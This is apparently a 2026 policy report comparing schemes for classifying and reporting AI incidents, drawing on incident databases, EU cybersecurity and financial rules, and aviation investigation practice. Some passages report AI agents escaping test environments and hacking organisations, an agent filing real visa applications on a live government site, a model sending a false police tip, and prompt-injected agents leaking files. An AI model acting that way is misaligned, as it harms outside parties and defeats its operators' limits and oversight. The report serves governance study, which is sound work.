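| GMF | Technical failure | Goal: translation. Methods: neural network, distributional learning. Failures: distributional bias, limited training data |
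| MIT causal | Origin of the harm | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | Probably AI system safety, failures and limitations |

Pittaras and McGregor published the GMF labels. The other labels follow from the definitions, but an annotator could defend different choices. Time in custody is arguably an observable loss, which would make the harm tangible. Police officers made the arrest, so the cause could be human. AIR's category for cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output would fit better than either of MIT's main options. The domain could also be misinformation, because the translation was false, or discrimination, because such software often handles Arabic dialects poorly.

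CSET's developers refined their definitions and examples to reduce this kind of disagreement, but Paeth and colleagues report that some remained, partly because annotators have different cultural experiences. This supports McGregor's view that reasonable people will classify incidents differently even when they use the same taxonomy.

Several taxonomies are useful because people search for different things. An engineer in Seoul who looks up translation failures would find the arrest beside a case of gender bias in Google Translate and a Chinese app that produced a racial slur. A police regulator would be more likely to search for wrongful arrests. The main drawback is the work of labeling incidents under each taxonomy. By 2024 AIID had more than 750 incidents, but only 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, so filtering by either taxonomy would have missed most of the collection.

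### Harms with no clear start or end

The editors of every database have to decide where one incident stops and another begins. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside the government knows exactly when the algorithm's faulty parts came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

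The scandal had identifiable victims, but some continuing harms are spread over many people and have no clear start or end. One AIID entry reports that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to users who already doubted the result. It is hard to show that any particular viewer was harmed, even if the recommendations damaged public debate.

AIID seems to have become stricter about such cases. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database includes harm to society as a whole. Atherton and McGregor's 2026 rules put aggregate studies in the "issues" category unless they identify specific events or a bounded episode. The newer rule makes entries easier to compare, but it removes some of the most widespread harms from the incident count.

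Editors may create one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if both would help people searching the database. This is sensible for an archive, but it means the number of entries is not a count of separate events.

### Why counts cannot be compared

In spring 2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The difference comes mostly from method. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AIM adds related articles to an event for only four days. A lawsuit or long investigation reported later may become a new entry, so one incident can appear several times. AIM also includes composite stories, which describe a general pattern or combine many cases.

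Pooling the databases does not solve this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to study how organisations respond to incidents. It does not remove duplicates across the three, so one incident could be counted three times. The duplicates may matter little when studying the kinds of response, but they mean the total cannot be used as a count of incidents.

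An event also reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells a reporter or an editor. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer in the United States to meet these conditions easily. In their contrasting example, a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model.

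AIID was English-only in 2021, and its editors still expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. According to Mengesha and colleagues, just 123 named contributors also supplied about 84% of its submissions. A country may therefore have no entries because it has no contributors, even if incidents occurred there. An official who used the map of incidents to decide where to send help would mostly be relying on where the press reports them.

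AIR shows the same effect within a single database. Harm had occurred in 179 of its 202 records of accidents and real-world attacks, but in only 5 of the 285 from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures. Overall, 38% of records involve real harm. That percentage would fall if researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents became no safer. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the 38% as a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect.

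Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether a product was becoming more dangerous. If the number of users triples and incidents double, incidents per user have fallen even though more people are being hurt. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want analysts to estimate exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately from harm. Companies rarely publish the figures needed to do this.

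### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in which Americans sought help from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

A search of AIID found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories. A language model estimated that the entries described 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the composite stories account for almost all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The apparent increase of at least five thousandfold therefore reflects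 a change in what people published.

AIM's raw counts were similarly misleading. It had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the totals from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all American chatbot users. They estimated that there were 34 million of these users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they inferred that about 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

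| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | About 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so they concluded that harm per use was falling even as total harm rose. They called this trend "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, 59% of simulations produced this label, 32% produced an unclassifiable trend, and 10% showed harm per use rising.

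The fall in harm per use is OpenAI's own reported improvement, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every chatbot. They calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all relevant conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones returns that share, averaged over the year. The improvement may not hold for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and often agree with whatever the user says. OpenAI's models also tend to do worse in long conversations, and several of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages.

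The exercise is still useful because it shows how little the incident counts contributed to the answer. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are becoming safer needs usage and testing data from the companies. For many other kinds of harm, no company has published such data.

### Whether the records can help in an emergency

The strongest objection to these databases is that their records have too little detail for emergency response. An official dealing with a faulty update needs to know which version is affected, who is running it, whether the developer has contained the fault and whom to call. An AIID description is usually about 500 characters long and may name a product without giving the version. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

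A more detailed schema does not help if the sources lack the information to fill it in. AIR has a field for the safeguards that were in place, but the sources for 390 of its 487 records do not mention any. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring are usually recorded only in companies' private documents. News reports are more likely to cover lawsuits, fines and public statements. A foreign authority could therefore learn from a database that a company had apologised, but not whether it had fixed the fault.

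AIID's editors acknowledge that their information is incomplete. Paeth and colleagues argue that some uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report. Logs may be missing or corrupted, customers may have altered the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. Organizations in aviation and cybersecurity report incidents despite similar gaps. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty openly, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels, so that experts can revise an entry as evidence arrives.

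This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for complete facts before recording an incident, but it is less convincing as a defence of public databases in an emergency. Aviation investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, whereas AIID's editors can only read what others have published. An official can use the label "potential" to judge how far to trust a claim, but the label does not supply the missing version number or customer list.

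The databases can help with the narrower task of finding earlier incidents with the same root cause, which assessors do under the escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose. A search of AIID might turn up a similar failure in another country within minutes, along with the names of the developer and the organisation that used the system. AIID also gives each event a permanent number, so officials in two countries can check that they are discussing the same one. Its editors took this idea partly from cybersecurity, where a shared catalogue assigns a standard identifier to each publicly known software flaw.

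## Cybersecurity schemes and the case for using them

That catalogue of software flaws is part of a larger system for acting on reports. Most countries have a national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which takes reports of attacks and failures, helps the victims and warns others who may be exposed. Hundreds of such teams, in more than 100 countries, belong to an association called FIRST and use it to find one another quickly. A Portuguese official who needed to trace the hypothetical dosing update at night would probably get further by calling Canada's cyber centre than by looking for an office that handles AI incidents.

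### The case for existing channels

Cyber teams already deal with failures that no attacker caused. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and cyber agencies in several countries published warnings the same day. A bad update to an AI product would spread in much the same way. Some of the same people would also need to know about it, since the hospital's security staff probably keep the list of what software runs where.

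American policy leans towards this view. The government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" instead of building a separate one (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). In *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, lists updating its main guide on cyber incident response among the next steps. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current administration's term for AI.) The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, has aligned its framework for AI incidents with the same guide.

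Speed is perhaps the best argument for using cybersecurity schemes. Cyber laws commonly require a first report within one to three days, while the EU AI Act usually allows 15 days. Cyber definitions also tend to cover threatened harm as well as actual harm. The US federal definition includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a system, so a security team can treat it as an incident before anyone is harmed.

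### How cyber schemes divide the work

Cybersecurity has separate schemes for the type of event, the attacker's methods, the severity and the legal duty to report, and a team can use several of them on one incident.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes a reference taxonomy that national teams use to sort incoming reports. Its 11 broad classes include malicious code, intrusions, availability, fraud and "other". VERIS, a vocabulary that the telecoms company Verizon developed for its yearly study of data breaches, describes incidents in more detail. Analysts record the actor, the action, the asset and the affected attribute (confidentiality, integrity or availability). The actions include error as well as hacking.

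MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists their goals, such as getting into a network, and the techniques they use to reach each one, such as phishing. Its main benefit is that it helps analysts link cases. Gomez and colleagues point out that analysts can use it to recognise a serious campaign by combining observations that each look minor.

The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System measures severity by combining eight weighted factors into a score from 0 to 100. The factors include the effect on the victim's functions, the information lost, the difficulty of recovery and the possible effect on other sectors. The score determines the incident's priority level, from "baseline" to "emergency", which officials use to decide which incident to work on first.

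The invented Lisbon case, in which a faulty update produced a tenfold overdose that a pharmacist caught, shows how differently these schemes handle an AI fault:

| Scheme | What it classifies | Likely result for the dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA taxonomy | Type of event | "Other" |
| VERIS | Actor, action, asset, attribute | Partner (the supplier), error, application, integrity |
| ATT&CK | Attackers' techniques | Nothing to record |
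| US scoring system | National priority | Low for one hospital, higher if many run the update |
| NIS2 | Duty to report | Possible duty for the hospital |

VERIS fits this case best because its designers allowed for mistakes by suppliers. ATT&CK doesn't help with this case, but it would be useful for describing a network break-in by an AI agent, since the agent would probably use techniques already in the catalogue.

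### NIS2's staged reports

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services such as energy, transport and health care. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on computer networks. Organisations covered by the law must report "significant" incidents, which are those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people.

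The organisation reports in stages, normally to its national CSIRT:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. This states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
3. Within one month of that notification, it sends a final report on the likely root cause, the remedies and any cross-border effects. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report and follows up later.

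The first stage requires very little information, so a 24-hour deadline is realistic. The cross-border question comes at this stage, whereas a developer can complete California's AI incident report without naming a country. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, and can offer practical help if the organisation requests it. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the national authorities must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay.

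NIS2 is broader than the AI Act in one important respect because it covers incidents that "could cause" harm. The Lisbon hospital might have to send an early warning even though the patient was unharmed, because a tenfold overdose could have killed. An EU regulation explicitly classifies incidents capable of causing a death as significant for cloud providers and some other digital companies. Before sending a warning, the hospital would have to accept that a wrong dose compromises the integrity of its data or services. That is a fair reading, but a busy security officer could equally decide that the computers were working and the pharmacy should handle the matter.

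NIS2 also lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. But its duty to inform other states applies only within the EU, so a hospital in Brazil with the same update would depend on informal contacts between response teams.

### DORA's test for a major incident

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must report "major" incidents, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 turns that word into a calculation. The incident must first have affected a critical service, such as one for which the firm needs a licence. It is then major if an intruder has gained access that may lead to data loss, or if it meets at least two of six criteria:

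- clients, counterparties or transactions, for example more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them
- reputation, for example coverage in the media
- time, meaning more than 24 hours in total, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function
- geography, meaning an effect in two or more member states
- data, meaning a loss that hurts the firm's business or its ability to meet its legal duties
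- cost, meaning more than €100,000

Suppose 800,000 people in Spain and Portugal use a bank's payment app. In March the AI system that screens payments for fraud starts to reject legitimate ones, and engineers fix it after 50 minutes. In May the same fault returns for 40 minutes and affects different customers. Neither failure attracts press coverage or causes any data loss.

| Measure | Threshold | March | May | Together |
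|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Over 10% or over 100,000 | 60,000 (7.5%) | 50,000 (6.3%) | **110,000 (13.8%)** |
| Transactions | Over 10% of the daily average | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Downtime | Over 2 hours | 50 minutes | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Member states | 2 or more | **2** | **2** | **2** |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | €70,000 | €45,000 | **€115,000** |
| Criteria met | At least 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

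Neither failure alone would require the bank to file a report. But DORA treats recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the test. Most firms must check for this every month. Here the combined figures meet three criteria. If the May failure had hit only customers already affected in March, the client count would have stayed at 60,000, but the cost and geography criteria would still have been enough.

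The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. European financial supervisors then assess whether authorities in other member states need to know.

Gomez and colleagues see DORA's thresholds as a middle ground between the AI Act's undefined "serious harm" and the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53. DORA's thresholds are low enough to catch ordinary failures, and the bank can check most of them against its own records. DORA's grouping rule is also an obvious model for AI incidents.

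However, the rule groups incidents only within one firm. If the same supplier's fraud filter failed once at a bank in Madrid and once at a bank in Vienna, neither bank would have a recurring incident, and supervisors might receive no report from either. For AI products with many customers, the supplier or a central authority would have to group the incidents.

### Too many forms

Cyber incident reporting is itself fragmented, so using its channels for AI incidents may not prevent fragmentation. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government count of 13 reporting forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 federal agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three accept another agency's form. US states have their own rules on data breaches, and India requires some reports within six hours.

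Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require organisations in critical sectors to report qualifying incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But these duties start only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline. The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

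Many commenters on the draft CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope and a closer match with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

In the meantime, CISA has improved its voluntary form by removing duplicate questions and, since November, asking about activity in ATT&CK's terms so that analysts can connect reports that would otherwise look unrelated (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Voluntary sharing is still vulnerable because it depends partly on a 2015 law that Congress has to keep renewing. Associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats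 create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026. An organisation would file through one portal run by ENISA, and the portal would pass the report to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers NIS2, DORA, the EU's data protection law and two others, but not the AI Act. It gives ENISA about 18 months after adoption to get the portal working, so organisations are very unlikely to be using it yet. Even once it is running, each law would keep its own criteria for when an incident must be reported. A bank whose AI system leaked customer data would fill in fewer forms, but its lawyers would still have to work out which laws applied.

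The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, has focused on what incident reports contain. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of data fields with shared definitions and a machine-readable version. The fields cover the reporting firm, the incident, its impact and its closure, and a firm can fill them in over successive reports. Regulators can adopt all or part of FIRE and keep their own reporting triggers and deadlines. A bank operating in five countries could therefore reuse most of its answers even if only three of them required a report.

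There is little public evidence that FIRE has been adopted. British regulators took it into account when they proposed new incident rules in December 2024, but that falls short of several countries exchanging reports in the format. The EU already has mandatory templates under DORA, and replacing them would cost firms money soon after they had built systems to comply.

Healey argues that harmonisation will keep failing until governments decide what they want reports for, because a report's purpose should determine its deadline and fields. This seems right and applies to AI as well. An authority trying to stop a faulty update needs a few facts today, whereas one that wants to know whether hiring tools discriminate needs figures on applicants and can wait a month for them.

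### The October 2026 practices for AI developers

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary guide that adapts cybersecurity practice to AI that acts without instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guide followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Hugging Face was one of the organisations breached.

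The agencies use the term "control incident" for significant "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that breaches its operator's limits, even if the effects stay inside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. In the guide, the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both.

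An agent that obeys commands an attacker has hidden in a web page is not "uninstructed", because it has followed instructions, though not its operator's. The agencies therefore don't treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is sensible because an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But the two may be hard to tell apart in the first few hours, when the developer has seen only what the agent did.

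The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In practical terms, the agencies ask developers to:

- limit each agent's access to what its task requires, and restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the security set-up
- build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly
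- agree in advance on criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses
- run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report an incident
- keep evidence and verify containment before restarting an agent
- notify affected parties and the government, and share information with the public

The guide also recommends outside auditors and, according to Johnson, warns developers against relying only on other AI systems to monitor their agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the guide calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis, and reports to NIST, the NSA and CISA on near misses as well as incidents.

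These are familiar cybersecurity measures, and a developer with a good security team could start on most of them right away. The severity scores are less mature. The agencies leave a shared scoring method for future work, so two companies could follow the guide faithfully and still score the same escape differently.

The guide may not remain the only federal channel for these reports. Hoefer notes that a White House task force has separately put a defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. If nobody merges the two channels, AI reporting in the United States will begin with the duplication that CIRCIA was meant to reduce.

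### AI incidents that do not fit

The usual objection to cyber channels is that security specialists think in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while many AI harms involve none of these. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, such as discrimination and user error. Cyber teams know intentional incidents well, and the October guide extends their work to one type of unintentional incident, in which agents exceed their instructions.

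| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | No |
| Commands hidden in an email make an agent leak files | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| An agent under test breaks into another company unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent files real visa applications instead of practice ones | Doubtful | Probably |
| A faulty update recommends a tenfold dose | Arguable, as a loss of integrity | No |
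| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Normally no | No |
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | Normally no | Normally no |

Hoefer describes the visa case, a real incident in which an Anthropic model was told to complete a practice copy of a government form, could not load it, and went to the State Department's live website instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A cyber analyst could reasonably close such a case, although it is an early sign that an agent will leave its test environment to finish a task.

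A second Anthropic case shows a weakness in short deadlines. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and informed the police in early October. Cyber deadlines usually start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so a 24-hour rule could have shortened the delay by several days at most, and would not have affected the two months before anyone noticed.

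Discrimination fits cybersecurity schemes worst. A hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity can stay available, keep its data secret and process every application as designed. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes a "violation of law", which a lawyer could argue covers illegal discrimination. But the phrase is listed alongside security policies and acceptable-use policies, and few security teams would read it so broadly. Most would also not know how to investigate the case, which requires statistics on applicants and some knowledge of employment law.

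Even a team that accepted a report of psychological harm would struggle to rate its severity. Gomez and colleagues applied their own escalation criteria to a wave of sexual deepfakes and to psychological harm from chatbots. Neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe. The scale had no descriptions for the main harms, which were distress, dependence and loss of dignity. The US cyber scoring system would probably do no better, since its factors mostly concern functions, information and recovery.

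### Adding AI fields to a cyber report

Supporters of cyber channels can reply that a form is easy to extend. CISA has already done something like this. In its fact sheet on an AI security playbook, CISA (2025) tells industry partners to use a checklist to share details of an AI incident, and also recommends its ordinary web form. One report can then reach people on duty at night, who can send a copy to an AI regulator.

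In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared AIID with AIAAIC and found that neither had fields for the version of the application, the cause of the incident, its severity, or psychological and human rights harm. Their schema adds all of these. A foreign CSIRT could use the version number to check whether anyone in its country was running the same software.

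Their taxonomy for telecoms and energy also shows the limits of this approach. Its severity levels run from "low" for brief slowdowns to "critical" for nationwide outages. If an AI system managing a mobile network gave slower service to districts where a minority lives, an operator could record the human rights harm in the new field, but the incident would still rank near the bottom. An official who started with the critical cases would see it last.

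Extra fields work well for an event that a cyber team would accept anyway, such as a stolen model, a hijacked agent or a faulty update that disrupts a hospital. They don't help with discrimination and most psychological harm, which don't qualify as incidents in the first place. NIS2 counts non-material damage to other people, which could well include distress, but only if an event has first compromised data or a service. An employer whose hiring tool discriminates while working as designed has no such event to report. To cover these harms, legislators would have to widen the definition of an incident and give CSIRTs either the staff to assess such cases or a duty to pass them to an authority that can.

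## Aviation schemes and the case for copying them

Aviation authorities judge an event by the danger to people, whether or not any data was compromised. A near collision between two jets counts as an incident even if every onboard computer worked as designed. This makes aviation the other obvious model for AI.

### The case for copying aviation

Supporters want to copy four features of aviation schemes: agreed classes of event, duties for governments to inform one another, reports of near misses, and protection for people who report. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which set out the design of AIID, credits much of the improvement in air safety to the study of past accidents and incidents in a shared database. It cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Better equipment and training also contributed to that fall, so the figure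 does not measure the effect of reporting alone.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis applies the argument to the EU AI Act and wants the EU to separate incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. *Beyond Training* adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate from one another, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Current AI laws mostly lack this separation. In Illinois, for example, a developer's report goes to the Attorney General as well as the emergency management agency.

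Some of aviation's features are already criteria for judging AI incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses it partly on whether it covers near misses and whether institutions have formal arrangements to share what they learn.

### Three classes of event

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. Its rules on investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has three main classes:

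- An accident kills or seriously injures someone, does structural damage that would normally need major repair, or leaves the aircraft missing or completely inaccessible.
- An incident is any other event that affects or could affect the safety of operation.
- A serious incident is an incident with a high probability of an accident.

ICAO says an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". Its thresholds for harm are quite exact. An injury is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours or breaks any bone other than a finger, toe or nose.

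ICAO's guidance offers a workable test for near misses, which the OECD's experts had found too hard to define. An investigator considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident, then looks at the defences that had not failed. If few or none remained, or only luck prevented the accident, the incident is classed as serious.

The invented Lisbon case would probably pass this test, since the pharmacist may have been the last person to check the dose. Two investigators could still disagree about whether a nurse would have caught the error, but they would be answering the same question.

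### What states owe one another

Suppose a Brazilian-built jet, registered in Ireland and leased to a Polish airline, slides off a runway in Croatia and a passenger breaks a leg. Croatia must notify Ireland (the state of registry), Poland (the state of the operator) and Brazil (the state of design and manufacture) "with a minimum of delay". It must also notify ICAO, because the aircraft is a jet. Croatia must send the notice even if some details are missing. If Croatia were unaware of a serious incident on its territory, Ireland or Poland would have to report it to Croatia.

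Croatia must also investigate, though it can delegate the work to another state. Ireland, Poland and Brazil may each send a representative with full access to the evidence. A country whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries may send an expert with narrower rights. If the accident happens over the high seas, the state of registry investigates.

The investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Annex 13 requires the investigation authority to be independent of the aviation regulator, and any proceedings over blame to be separate from the investigation. Courts cannot normally use cockpit recordings or witness statements from the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to future inquiries. ICAO reasons that witnesses who fear disclosure will stop talking openly. Prosecutors can still build a case from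 other evidence, so the rule does not grant immunity.

The investigating state should publish its final report within 12 months if possible. When it recommends a safety measure to another state, that state has 90 days to describe its planned response or explain why it won't act.

Governments do not have to follow every ICAO standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires them to notify ICAO when their rules or practices differ from one. ICAO asks for these notices after each amendment, and other provisions cover publishing the differences for aviation users. A few duties allow no exception. For example, the state where an accident involving death or serious injury happens must hold an inquiry and share the findings with the state of registry.

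A similar register for AI could help even without a common definition. An official in Lisbon could look up California's entry and see which events developers there do not have to report.

### Shared records in the EU

States use a system called ADREP to send ICAO data on accidents and on incidents they investigate involving larger aircraft. The ADREP taxonomy supplies codes for details such as the type of event and the phase of flight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) calls for databases compatible with this taxonomy and with ECCAIRS, the software that all EU member states use to store reports. Member states' reports also go into a European Central Repository, so investigators in Helsinki and Lisbon can search the same records.

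The regulation's drafters included near misses because the rate of fatal accidents had been fairly constant for a decade, and they thought that learning only from accidents would bring little further improvement.

A separate list determines which events people must report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) groups these events under headings such as aircraft operation, technical condition and maintenance, air navigation services, and aerodromes and ground services. A mechanic can therefore check the maintenance list without judging what "serious" means.

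Under EU Regulation 376/2014, an individual has 72 hours to report an event after becoming aware of it, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. An organisation then has 72 hours after becoming aware of the event to inform the authority, according to *Regulation 376/2014*, an entry in the aviation safety reference work SKYbrary. Voluntary systems collect hazards that the mandatory reporting list leaves out.

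Aviation's rules for sharing incident reports provide wider access than those for AI. A member state should have access to reports about events on its own territory even if the airline reported them elsewhere. The amended AI Act does not guarantee member states equivalent access when a report goes to the AI Office.

The EU also promotes a "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience. An article quoted in *European Union Regulations* excludes wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk from this protection. The European Commission later found that the regulation had produced more and better reports, but that the just-culture rules were hard to put into practice.

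### Grading how bad it could have been

A near miss can be more worrying than an accident. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) gives an example from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. When a vehicle badly damages an aircraft on the ground, the event is classified as an accident, while two aircraft barely missing each other in flight is classified only as a serious incident, even though the near miss carried more risk.

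The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS) corrects for this by grading the danger and ignoring the outcome. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), each event receives a letter and a digit. The letter shows how bad the worst likely accident would have been, from X for more than 100 possible deaths down to E for minor damage or injuries that are not life-changing. A means no accident was likely. The digit, from 0 to 9, shows how much protection remained, and 0 means the accident happened.

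To find the digit, an analyst uses a list of barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight:

1. design and maintenance (5)
2. planning (2)
3. rules and procedures (3)
4. human awareness and action (2)
5. warning systems (3)
6. late recovery (1)
7. protections that soften the outcome, including luck (1)
8. low energy, for certain lesser accidents only (1)

The analyst adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked. Earlier barriers add nothing to the total. A total of 1 or 2 gives a digit of 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives a digit of 2, and so on.

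Suppose a van strays onto a runway as a jet with 180 passengers is about to take off. The worst likely outcome is a runway collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The digit depends on what prevents the collision. If all later barriers remain, the scores are:

| What prevents the collision | Weights that count | Total | Score | Colour | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot brakes at the last moment | 1 + 1 | 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
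| An alarm alerts the controller in time | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| The controller notices the van before any alarm | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |

Nobody is hurt in any of these cases, so a scale of realised harm would rate them the same. ERCS rates the first as a hundred times riskier than the second. The damaged aircraft in EASA's example would score no higher than I0, a value of 10,000, if no lives were at risk.

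However, the result is sensitive to the analyst's guesses about a collision that did not happen. If the analyst decides that nothing would have made the collision less severe, the total in the second case falls from 5 to 4, which changes the score to X2 and the colour to red and raises the risk value tenfold.

Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Scheme* (ERCS), suggests that investigators use red and high yellow scores to find likely serious incidents among a large number of reports. She adds that a country's aviation regulator and investigators may both score an event, and should agree on whose score takes precedence. Even aviation has several risk scales, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) includes procedures for converting scores from two other scales into ERCS scores.

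An AI version would help an authority find the Lisbon case among thousands of harmless errors. But ERCS relies on an analyst's estimate of how many people were at risk. The faulty dose threatened one patient, which suggests the letter I, while the update that caused it might have threatened hundreds in other hospitals, which suggests X. If the digit is the same, the choice of letter changes the risk value by a factor of 100. The barriers would also be harder to weigh, since a pharmacist's check may be thorough in one hospital and a formality in another.

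### Confidential reports to NASA

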